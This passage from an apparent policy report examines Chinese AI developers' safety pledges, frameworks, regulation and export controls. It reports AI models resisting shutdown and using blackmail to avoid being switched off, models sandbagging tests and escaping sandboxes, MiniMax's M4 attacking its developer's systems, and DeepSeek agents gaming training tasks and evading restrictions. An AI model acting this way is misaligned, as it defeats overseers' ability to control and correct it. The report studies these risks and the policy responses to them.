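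The academy runs its own safety tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the academy invited Chinese companies to register for the 2026 round, so a company that expects a poor result can presumably choose not to register. The academy's benchmark originally covered forbidden content, data security and social ethics, and a 2025 revision added a category for frontier risks.

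The think tank's report discusses loss of control. It describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 refused to be shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs to avoid being switched off. The pledge does not require signatories to run such tests on their own models.

Signing a pledge is weak evidence of what a company does. Moonshot did not appear among the first signatories, but it published red-teaming scores for K2 and hacking scores for K3.1 Pro. Outsiders can learn more about its models from those scores than they could from a signature.

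### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced a separate pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to it at first, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) says the organizers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, but does not name them.

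MiniMax signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 7 February 2025, just before the follow-up summit in Paris, along with 01.AI, Nvidia and the American start-up Magic (MLex, 2025). That brought the total to 20 signatories. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists no later additions, so Moonshot and StepFun have not signed.

Singer finds a good deal of overlap between the two pledges, including red-teaming, transparency about what models can do, and a team responsible for safety. The Chinese pledge has more on data and infrastructure security and a specific line on open releases, which matters for companies that publish their weights. The Seoul pledge is mainly about red lines. A signatory decides in advance which abilities would be too dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them, and it promises to publish these rules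 in a frontier safety framework.

The Chinese pledge required MiniMax to red-team M4 before release. Under the Seoul pledge, MiniMax should also have decided before training what it would do with a model that could break out of a sandbox and attack other machines. M4 did this and MiniMax responded, but the company does not appear to have published a rule beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether the response was as strict as it would have thought necessary before it had a flagship model to sell.

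### The missing frameworks

METR is an American research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025, none of them Chinese. Two months earlier, AI Frontiers had found that compliance with the Seoul pledge was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled it.

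MiniMax had still not published a framework by December 2026, after having 22 months to do so. It was not the only signatory without one, since there were 20 signatories and METR listed only twelve frameworks. Moonshot and StepFun have not published one either, but they never promised to.

The companies could have built on existing work. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, published a detailed process for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. MiniMax and StepFun are also based in Shanghai.

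METR identifies nine elements that the published frameworks tend to share. Moonshot's statements about K3.1 Pro and MiniMax's about M4 contain parts of some of them, as a comparison on six of the nine shows:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 | Moonshot on K3.1 Pro | MiniMax on M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability thresholds | 9 | An aim not to extend the frontier in hacking | None stated |
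| Measures to limit misuse | 12 | Removed security training data | Weakened the public version's cyber abilities |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Implied by the aim | Weights wait for evaluations, with no failing result stated |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | None stated | None stated |
| Timing of tests | 9 | No general rule | Before the weights come out |
| Accountability | 12 | None stated | Third-party evaluation promised |

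These statements are a start, but each covers only one model or one kind of danger. MiniMax has not promised to treat M4.1 the way it is treating M4, and StepFun does not appear to have published anything comparable for Step 5.

Protecting a model's weights from theft is another common element, found in eleven of the frameworks. This makes little sense for a model whose weights anyone may download, so an open-weight company can't simply copy an American framework. It would need stricter tests before release instead, and would still have to protect any version it doesn't release.

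A published framework doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached a red line. Critics could see this because the earlier promises were public. If Moonshot privately relaxed its standard for releasing a model, outsiders would have no earlier public version to compare it with.

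### The European code and the superintelligence statement

None of the three appears to have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission published the list of signatories in August 2025, as Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, noted in *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025).

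The code requires more of companies than the Chinese pledge does. According to METR, signatories must define measurable levels of risk for each serious danger, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. This lets a developer watch for that level before the model reaches it. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, so it has a stronger commercial reason than Moonshot or StepFun to show foreign regulators that it meets such standards.

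Signatories of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (now called Z.ai abroad), signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) also counts six staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but none of those companies' leaders.

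Yang, Yan and Jiang do not appear to have signed the statement. A founder can think superintelligence very dangerous and still consider a ban unworkable or harmful, so declining to sign isn't evidence that he sees no danger. Yang's position is clearer than the others' because three months later, at AGI-Next, he endorsed continuing development despite a possible threat to humanity, which is hard to reconcile with the statement.

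Zhang's signature shows that the head of a Chinese AI company could publicly support the ban. It is weaker evidence of how his company operates, as the institute's index shows.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety. Existential safety concerns a company's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, including its plans for controlling such systems.

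The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Five companies replied, and Z.ai was the only Chinese one. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

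| Company | Country | Overall grade | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

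All three Chinese companies failed on existential safety, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. A company's home country is a poor predictor of its grade, although the top four are all American or American-owned.

Z.ai's results show that signing a pledge doesn't guarantee much action on safety. Its chief executive backed the superintelligence ban, and the company joined the Seoul pledge at the start, but it still hasn't published a framework, and the reviewers gave it an F for existential safety. They did find it more transparent than the other two Chinese companies, with some safety research built into its products.

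The institute's main advice to all three Chinese companies, almost word for word, was to publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy, and to do more than follow government guidance. It also wrote that their ratings largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment rather than leadership by the companies. Even the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba each received for safety frameworks therefore owes a lot to rules that also apply to other Chinese developers.

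#### What a missing grade means

The institute chose companies by their models' positions on the Arena leaderboard on 11 April 2026, their continued investment in frontier models, and their region. It did not assess the safety of Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun before leaving them out. It included Mistral so that the index would have a European company. DeepSeek was outside the leaderboard's top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research.

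Moonshot launched K2.6 ten days after that leaderboard snapshot and K3 in July, the month the index appeared. A later snapshot might well have led to Moonshot's inclusion. The omission is a significant gap in a guide to frontier safety, since Artificial Analysis ranked a Moonshot model third in the world, but it isn't a judgement on Moonshot.

A D or an F seems the best guess for how each of the three would have scored, given the evidence available in June and the fact that six of the nine graded companies scored D+ or lower. None of the three had a published framework, which would have counted against them. MiniMax would have benefited from the indicator on joining the Seoul pledge. Moonshot would have benefited a little from the indicator on whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, because of Yang's remarks at AGI-Next.

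That guess could be wrong for any one of them. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. A survey lets companies fill the gaps, but Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun didn't get that chance. It would be misleading to quote DeepSeek's F as though it applied to them.

Much of the most important evidence also came after 3 June, including the government tests of K3, Moonshot's curbs on K3.1 Pro and M4's attack on MiniMax's systems. Some of this evidence would probably have raised the companies' grades and some would have lowered them.

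#### The institute's own position

The Future of Life Institute both grades companies and campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It organized the superintelligence statement, and separate indicators in its index give companies credit for endorsing that statement and for answering the institute's survey. Some reviewers have campaigned too, including David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

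The endorsement indicator probably has little effect on the overall score. It is one of ten indicators in its area, and there are six areas, so with equal weights it would account for about a sixtieth of the score. Making existential safety one of the six areas matters ten times as much. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is very unlikely could reasonably give that area less weight, which might change the companies' overall order. But the evidence under each indicator, such as whether a company has published a framework, doesn't depend on the institute's opinions, and anyone can check it.

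## What Chinese regulation asks of the companies

Chinese law requires a developer to test a chatbot for forbidden content before offering it to the public. No binding rule appears to require testing whether the model can help build a weapon or escape human control. Official documents have discussed both dangers since 2024, in increasingly direct language, but they are only advisory. In October 2026 the government proposed banning the export of AI technology for writing malware, while promising easy approval for most open releases.

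### Before a chatbot opens to the public

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, quotes the measures' commitment to "equal emphasis on development and security".

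For a public chatbot, the process has four main steps:

1. **Check the training data.** The developer must use lawful sources and sample the material for illegal content. Under the 2024 test standard, it must reject a source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. **Assess the model.** The developer, or a firm it hires, tests the model's answers against the standard.
3. **File with the regulator.** The developer sends the CAC's provincial office its assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also enters its algorithm in a national register.
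4. **Monitor the service.** After launch, the developer must stop illegal output, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and report the matter to the authorities.

The third step is officially a filing but in practice works like a licence, because companies wait for approval before they release a chatbot to the public. MiniMax was among the first companies to receive approval, in August 2023. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were putting their own questions to companies' models, and named Moonshot among the companies under review.

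### What the test covers

National Technical Committee 260, or TC260, writes China's cybersecurity standards. It published the test standard in February 2024, and a national standard that built on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promoting terrorism, obscenity |
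| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, religion, sex or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Defamation, exposing private data |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information |

The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them for the first test, in which at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a second test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. In a third, it may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, many of them about Chinese politics, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by training its model to refuse everything.

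Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions in the first test ask for help growing a dangerous pathogen. If the model gives useful answers to all 20 and acceptable answers to the rest, it scores 98% and passes comfortably. The developer could also have left those 20 questions out, because the 31 risks don't include help with making weapons. A tester might ask about bombs under "promoting terrorism", but neutral, accurate laboratory instructions don't promote terrorism.

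The standard tests the model's answers to questions. It does not require a tester to give the model a computer and then try to stop it. The model could therefore pass with full marks and later, while working as an agent on a company's computers, rewrite the script meant to shut it down.

In the introduction to the 2024 version of its standard, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. But it attached no test or pass mark to that advice. A company that spends its last weeks before a launch on what the regulator will check therefore has good reason to work on political answers first. Kimi K2.5 is stricter in refusing political questions than questions about weapons, which is what these incentives would tend to produce.

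The 2023 rules also fit open weights poorly. They regulate a service, which a company can correct or switch off. Moonshot needs approval to run the Kimi chatbot in China, but uploading weights to an American website isn't obviously a service to the Chinese public. Either way, the regulator can't reach foreign users who download them.

More recent binding rules deal mainly with other harms. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes a final regulation on companion chatbots that bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14. This matters to MiniMax because of its companion app, Talkie. The revised Cybersecurity Law also has a new clause on AI, which the newsletter interprets as a sign of continued attention from policymakers. The clause makes the state responsible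 for monitoring risks and does not require developers to run any particular test.

### How official documents came to name catastrophe

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. It is general advice to China's developers, users and regulators, which makes it different from a company's frontier safety framework despite the similar name.

#### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

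According to SESEC's English edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), TC260 released the first version on 9 September 2024 to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. The framework covered misuse and loss of control. TC260 warned that AI could make it easier for people without expertise to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also said that future AI might gather resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. AI Safety in China called this a "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

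Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, considers TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and treats the document as a guide to how Chinese experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. TC260 paid more attention to open models than in the first version, including the possibility that criminals would use them to train malicious models. A researcher quoted by China Daily (2025) said that a new section brought "humanity's long-term survival and development" into AI safety governance.

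TC260 also added practical advice. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, this includes keeping a way to restore an earlier version of a model, checking outside tools and logging what a system does. All three would help a company that had lost track of an agent, though they are also ordinary good practice in software.

#### Version 3.0

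The third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend", in which models learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves. It asks whether people will still be able to predict and control the speed and direction of this process. Chinese developers can no longer dismiss the worry as a foreign one, but MiniMax later advertised this process as one of M4's strengths.

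TC260 also describes behaviour it wants developers to take seriously. It writes that some models have altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others recognized that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of isolated environments to improve their test scores and then entered real systems elsewhere. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control a model, interrupt it or trust its test results. Eleven weeks later, MiniMax disclosed M4's escape from its sandbox.

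The committee also notes that people can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer can't repair every copy. It criticizes closed models because one company sets their safety rules and outsiders struggle to audit them. Both criticisms are fair, but the worst case is worse for open models, because a company can change a badly designed rule in a closed model after somebody complains.

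The principles in version 3.0 call for timely action against risks to human survival, for keeping AI under human control, and for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic risk. Work on the guidelines is at an early stage. TC260 wants experts to study what they should be, and it has not set a level of ability at which a company must stop.

#### Other official voices

The CAC raised the issues of loss of control and the combination of AI and biology shortly before version 3.0 appeared, according to the September briefs in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie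 Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape control, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it considered a loss of control unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most had inadequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. A regulator who shared these priorities would work on hacking before loss of control, and the October export proposals have the same emphasis.

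### Which texts bind a company

| Text | Binding on companies? | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 generative AI rules | Yes | Not named |
| 2024 test standard | In practice, through the filing | Named in the introduction, with no test |
| Companion chatbot regulation | Yes | Not its subject |
| AI Safety Governance Frameworks | No | Discussed at length in 3.0 |
| Qiushi essay | No | Named, including a threat to human survival |
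| Export registration (October 2026) | Yes | No safety test |
| Export ban on AI malware technology | Once the final list takes effect | Covers misuse for cyberattacks |

The Chinese documents with the strongest language about catastrophe require the least of companies. The same is true in other countries, since governments everywhere find it easier to agree on a warning than on a standard that models must pass. A company can therefore obey all the binding rules and still know very little about how dangerous its model is.

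Advisory texts can still carry some weight. On the state television programme News 1+1, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies, although it is not compulsory (transcript in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A developer whose model caused serious damage would struggle to explain why it had ignored a risk the government's own experts had described. This pressure works best after an accident, and by then a developer cannot recall open weights.

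A Chinese standards body has published a report on AI agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China. If a binding rule later cited such standards, Moonshot and StepFun, which both sell agents, would have to follow them.

### The October export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. The public had until 15 November to comment. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson explained the plan in 新华网's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

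The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and varying it, which helps malware evade detection. The spokesperson said that such technology could be used against critical infrastructure and defence systems, and could threaten humanity's common security if a hostile group obtained it. The draft would also require a licence to export AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The ministry presented the controls partly as a way to keep AI under human control, though both examples concern people misusing AI.

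#### What open-weight developers would have to do

A developer that wanted to publish restricted AI technology openly would get an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as approval more or less on declaration. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through an open release or an academic paper. They also would not cover access through an app, a website or a paid connection to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

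The controls would cover installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers, and the ministry mentions automatic approval only for lower-risk cases, such as hosting the model on a cloud the Chinese company owns. The rules would therefore make it easier to release a model openly than to install it for one foreign bank. That is hard to justify as a precaution against misuse, because the bank is a known customer and an open release also reaches criminals. It makes more sense if the government also wants foreign developers to build on Chinese models, and the spokesperson listed open-source cooperation among the aims.

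The effect of the controls depends largely on how officials classify general-purpose models. Kimi K3.1 Pro can find software flaws and write working exploits, so it can probably write malware too. Moonshot could publish it with an automatic licence if officials treated it as a vulnerability tool, but publishing it could be illegal if they treated it as malware technology. The spokesperson did not settle this question, but said that the great majority of AI technology will remain free to export. Concordia AI summed up the controls as "not the end of open weight".

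In her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is letting companies release the models for now, while making clear that it could stop them.

#### Registration has already begun

One part of the plan took effect at once. The Commerce Ministry requires companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies, including by licensing them for use abroad (商务部, 2026). The requirement lasts until the final list takes effect and covers exports that were already under way.

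MiniMax and DeepSeek registered within days, according to one of the state broadcaster's social media accounts, cited in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) adds that MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some it had yet to release. The unreleased models could include M4, which came out six weeks later. Neither report mentions Moonshot or StepFun.

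The form covers who is exporting the technology, who will receive it and where, what it is for and what it is worth. It doesn't cover whether the model can help with a cyberattack or has ever escaped from a sandbox, so officials will learn from the form which models are leaving the country but not how dangerous they are. For an open release, a company can't even give a useful answer about the recipient.

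The controls probably did not cause Moonshot to weaken K3.1 Pro. The company announced the change only eight days after the draft came out, and it had trained both versions of the model by then. It could have known about the draft in advance, but there is no evidence that it did. The draft more closely fits MiniMax's later decision to offer M4's full cyber abilities only to domestic institutions, since offering those abilities abroad might require a licence or break the ban.

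### The promised AI law

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. For open-weight developers, it matters where that life cycle ends. Standards for training and testing could require a check for dangerous abilities before a developer publishes the weights, but standards for operating a model would do little about downloaded copies.

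The announcement was not binding and set no test for open models. Legal scholars have written several model laws, including one from a group at Nanjing University, but these are proposals to the legislature. Webster judged in August that China wanted both open models and security and had not decided how to balance them. Xi Jinping's speech in July supports that reading, since he asked for openness in the first of his four points on AI and for "security and controllability" in the second.

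A binding law could close the gap in the existing tests with fairly little extra work. The CAC already collects an assessment from every developer of a public chatbot, so it could add tests for weapons help, hacking and resistance to shutdown to that assessment. For open-weight models, it would also need to ask for the results before release and specify which results would prevent the release.

### Warnings that officials welcome and warnings they reject

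Chinese institutions publish their own warnings, but officials have dismissed some foreign ones as "fearmongering". These positions are compatible if officials object to who gives the warning and what they want done about it. TC260 can say that AI might escape human control and ask for international cooperation, whereas an American executive who says much the same and concludes that China must not get ahead is asking for something that harms China.

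State television made this connection in its programme on version 3.0. The interviewer raised recent calls by American technology executives to slow down the training of frontier models, and noted that some of them had then described China's AI strength as a risk to American national security. TC260 makes a similar complaint in the framework itself, listing among the risks to AI safety that "certain countries" use export controls to block AI supply chains. The Commerce Ministry proposed China's own AI controls a month later.

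Some foreign warnings probably serve commercial or national interests, and a Chinese official has reason to be suspicious of them. But a warning can be true whatever the motive of the person giving it. TC260 treats shutdown and sandbox incidents as serious, and American companies and researchers have reported the same kinds of incidents with their own models.

No regulator appears to have published a list of acceptable remarks about AI risk, so founders have to infer what they can safely say. They are probably safest following the official wording that AI must stay under human control, developers should prevent misuse, and countries should cooperate. Since September 2024, they have also been able to cite a document written for the government when they say that AI might one day escape control. Calls for China to slow down and claims that Chinese models are especially dangerous seem riskier,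 because both resemble the foreign arguments that officials reject.

The limits may be wider than a cautious founder would assume. Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed the superintelligence statement, and his company still operates. The state-run Global Times reported M4's attack in a story about Chinese companies strengthening their security. That suggests a company can admit to a frightening result if it also announces a precaution, though one favourable article is weak evidence of what the regulator would tolerate. Companies tend to be careful when they don't know the limits. The founder of one start-up told 财联社 that, before the October announcement, small companies had to judge for themselves what the export rules allowed, and that many had been cautious about foreign business as a result.

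## Why the companies say so little: the explanations tested

Of eight explanations for why Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun say so little about catastrophic risk, two have the most support. Many Chinese AI engineers think their models are still too far behind the American ones to escape human control, and Chinese companies seem to treat safety rules as the government's job. Neither explanation accounts for all three facts about these companies: their founders seldom warn of danger, they have released models without relevant tests, and none of them has published a safety framework.

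### Four companies for comparison

DeepSeek and Zhipu have not stayed silent, although they follow the same Chinese regulations as the three companies, face the same shortage of advanced chips and also publish their models' weights. So probably none of those conditions is enough on its own to silence a company. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral don't answer to Chinese regulators in the same way, so their safety failings probably have other causes.

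DeepSeek has been frank about one part of the problem, the misbehaviour of agents in training. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandboxes in which the company trains its agents, about 3 million a day in a single unit of the system. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is its last author. The paper lists "Agent execution is untrustworthy" among the conditions that shaped the system's design. Agents searched the platform's files for leftover answers and tried to forge requests from users. After the engineers restricted access, one agent tried to get round the restrictions and forced a filesystem to shut down.

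Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, fairly cites DeepSeek's paper as evidence that Chinese companies are aware of the risks from agents. But the engineers are describing agents that cheat on their training tasks and damage the machines they run on, sometimes through ordinary mistakes, and they aren't warning about catastrophe. Still, an agent that works around a new restriction is a small example of what worries people who fear loss of control. DeepSeek published the paper in English under its founder's name.

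Zhipu's leaders have gone further in one respect. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Yet in an interview shortly before Zhipu's stock-market listing, quoted in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhang described a "closed loop" in which a model acts on the world, learns from the result and modifies itself. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, told the AGI-Next summit in January 2026 that machines should learn self-awareness and might one day be conscious. ChinaTalk's abridged translation of his remarks includes no warning about either. Zhang's positions are compatible, because the superintelligence statement would allow such work once scientists broadly agree that it is safe. But Zhipu has published no rule for deciding when it is safe.

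xAI and Mistral both received an F in the Future of Life Institute's index, below Zhipu and Alibaba. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for years and in September 2026 backed a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of the most advanced models. A founder can therefore speak loudly about danger while his company does badly on safety.

*Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about a two-week visit in July 2026, makes a similar point. The host found Chinese safeguards weaker than the leading American ones, but thought that leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic would remove much of the gap. He cites tests by FAR.AI in which xAI's Grok was easier to break than those two companies' models, and Chinese models were easier still. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, but a Chinese monitoring site run by Concordia AI ranks the companies in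 much the same order.

### The founders do not expect catastrophe

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in September 2026 that nobody in China talks about AI doom, according to IT之家. If that is true because Chinese founders see no danger, we would expect them to dismiss the risk when asked and take no expensive precautions against it.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot gave early answers that fit this explanation well, but his later ones don't, because he has since said that AI could threaten humanity. Yan Junjie of MiniMax reportedly admitted he was afraid of models surpassing people. Jiang Daxin of StepFun has no recorded answer to the question, so the explanation can't be tested on him.

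A milder version of this explanation fits the evidence better. In this version, founders think that catastrophe is possible but that people can prevent it as they go along. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, described a survey that found a similar view in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview from October 2025. The Chinese respondents thought that AGI might threaten human existence but wanted developers to build it anyway, because they considered the risks largely controllable. Tse also noted that China's income per person grew more than 140-fold within his parents' lifetime, which gives people good reason to expect new technology to improve their lives. Yang made much the same argument about risk at AGI-Next.

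The milder version is hard to disprove, however, because it can explain both silence and action. If a company says nothing, its founder must think there is little to worry about. If it weakens a model's hacking ability, as Moonshot and MiniMax both did, the founder must think the risk is manageable. The explanation therefore can't predict which of these a company will do. It does describe Yang's stated views accurately, and it doesn't require a hidden motive.

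Musk's case shows that a founder's beliefs may have little effect on what the company does. If Yang, Yan and Jiang became as alarmed as Musk says he is, their interviews would change, but their companies might still release models without testing them for dangerous abilities.

### Their models are too far behind to be dangerous

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave this explanation on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei published his call to slow down. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026) reports Xu's view that American developers may see a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. Xu concluded that Chinese developers might need to speed up "to the level that they could also feel the risks". He also wanted to balance developing AI with managing its risks.

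Huawei is China's main supplier of AI computing equipment, so faster development would be good for its business. But others without that interest agree with Xu's premise. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that people at American labs "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier (Stan, 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*). Tang Jie said in January that the gap with American models might even be widening, because the Americans keep their best work private.

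The best first-hand evidence is Lin's *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (2026), an article in the Austrian outlet Jetzt. The Chinese engineers and AI safety specialists Lin interviewed said they were well aware of existential risks. But they saw loss of control as an American problem for now, and were much more concerned with catching up. These interviews are better evidence than a founder's speech because they include people who work on safety and have no obvious reason to play the danger down.

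Being behind may also make safety research seem less urgent. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, says that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. They can copy published training methods, but they can't rely on American safety test results, because Anthropic's tests of Claude don't show what Kimi will do.

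If companies become careful as they approach the frontier, the ones with stronger models should act first. That is roughly what happened in late 2026:

- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro in October.
- MiniMax weakened M4 in December and delayed its weights.
- StepFun, whose Step 5 was less capable than those two models, announced no precaution.

Xu's reasoning also fits the timing of M4's escape. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Less than five months later, MiniMax disclosed that M4 had attacked the company's own infrastructure. That gap fits UK AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking.

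Moonshot's earlier releases contradict the pattern. The company published a refusal test for K2 in July 2025, but its announcements for K2.5, K2.6 and K3 included nothing comparable, although each model was more capable than the last. K2.5's weapons-related abilities were also similar to those of leading American models, so Moonshot was not far behind in that field in early 2026. It may still have thought it was far behind, since it published no test of those abilities.

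The main weakness in Xu's argument is that a developer finds out a model is dangerous by testing it, and building a stronger model without testing it won't help. The statement "We have not felt the risk" is therefore reassuring only if the company has looked for the risk. Outside researchers discovered K2.5's weapons-related abilities from weights that Moonshot had already published.

### They leave safety to the state

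The best guess of The Cognitive Revolution's host is that Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments never published their frameworks because setting standards is seen as the government's job. He thinks companies and officials have settled on this division of labour, so a company that published its own standards would be overstepping. He spoke to researchers and company leaders under rules that prevent him from naming them, so nobody can check whether any of the three companies told him this.

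Chinese AI companies deal with the internet regulator every week and sometimes every day, according to the same episode. They could raise a worry with officials privately without outsiders hearing about it. Tse says that China's technology and policy circles are closely intertwined, whereas Silicon Valley and Washington have quite different cultures. The government is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, so companies have some reason to wait rather than write rules they may soon have to replace.

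If the explanation is right, official bodies should discuss catastrophe more openly than companies do, and companies should do little more than binding rules require. The first prediction is correct. Official documents since 2024 have described loss of control in more detail than any statement by Yang, Yan or Jiang. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI also published a detailed process for managing frontier risks, while the companies published none.

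The second prediction holds less well. No binding rule appears to have required Moonshot to remove security material from K3.1 Pro's training, or MiniMax to wait for third-party evaluations of M4. MiniMax also signed the Seoul commitments, which ask each company to write its own rules, and that was a strange choice if it thought writing them would overstep. It may have seen signing as a diplomatic gesture and the rules as a matter for officials, but there is no evidence of its reasoning.

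#### Deference or fear

A company might keep quiet because it willingly defers to the state or because it is afraid. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists because they are promoting AI as a source of economic growth. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. One Chinese software entrepreneur would speak to Lin only anonymously because the subject was sensitive.

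Fear explains why staff say little to reporters, but the explanation has clear limits. Concordia AI, working from Beijing, publishes safety comparisons of 47 models in both Chinese and English, apparently without difficulty. Zhang Peng signed a call for a ban on superintelligence and still runs Zhipu. The posts that censors removed were about car crashes that had already happened, and officials may well be less sensitive about a hypothetical loss of control, which they discuss themselves.

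### Investors, competition and scarce computing power

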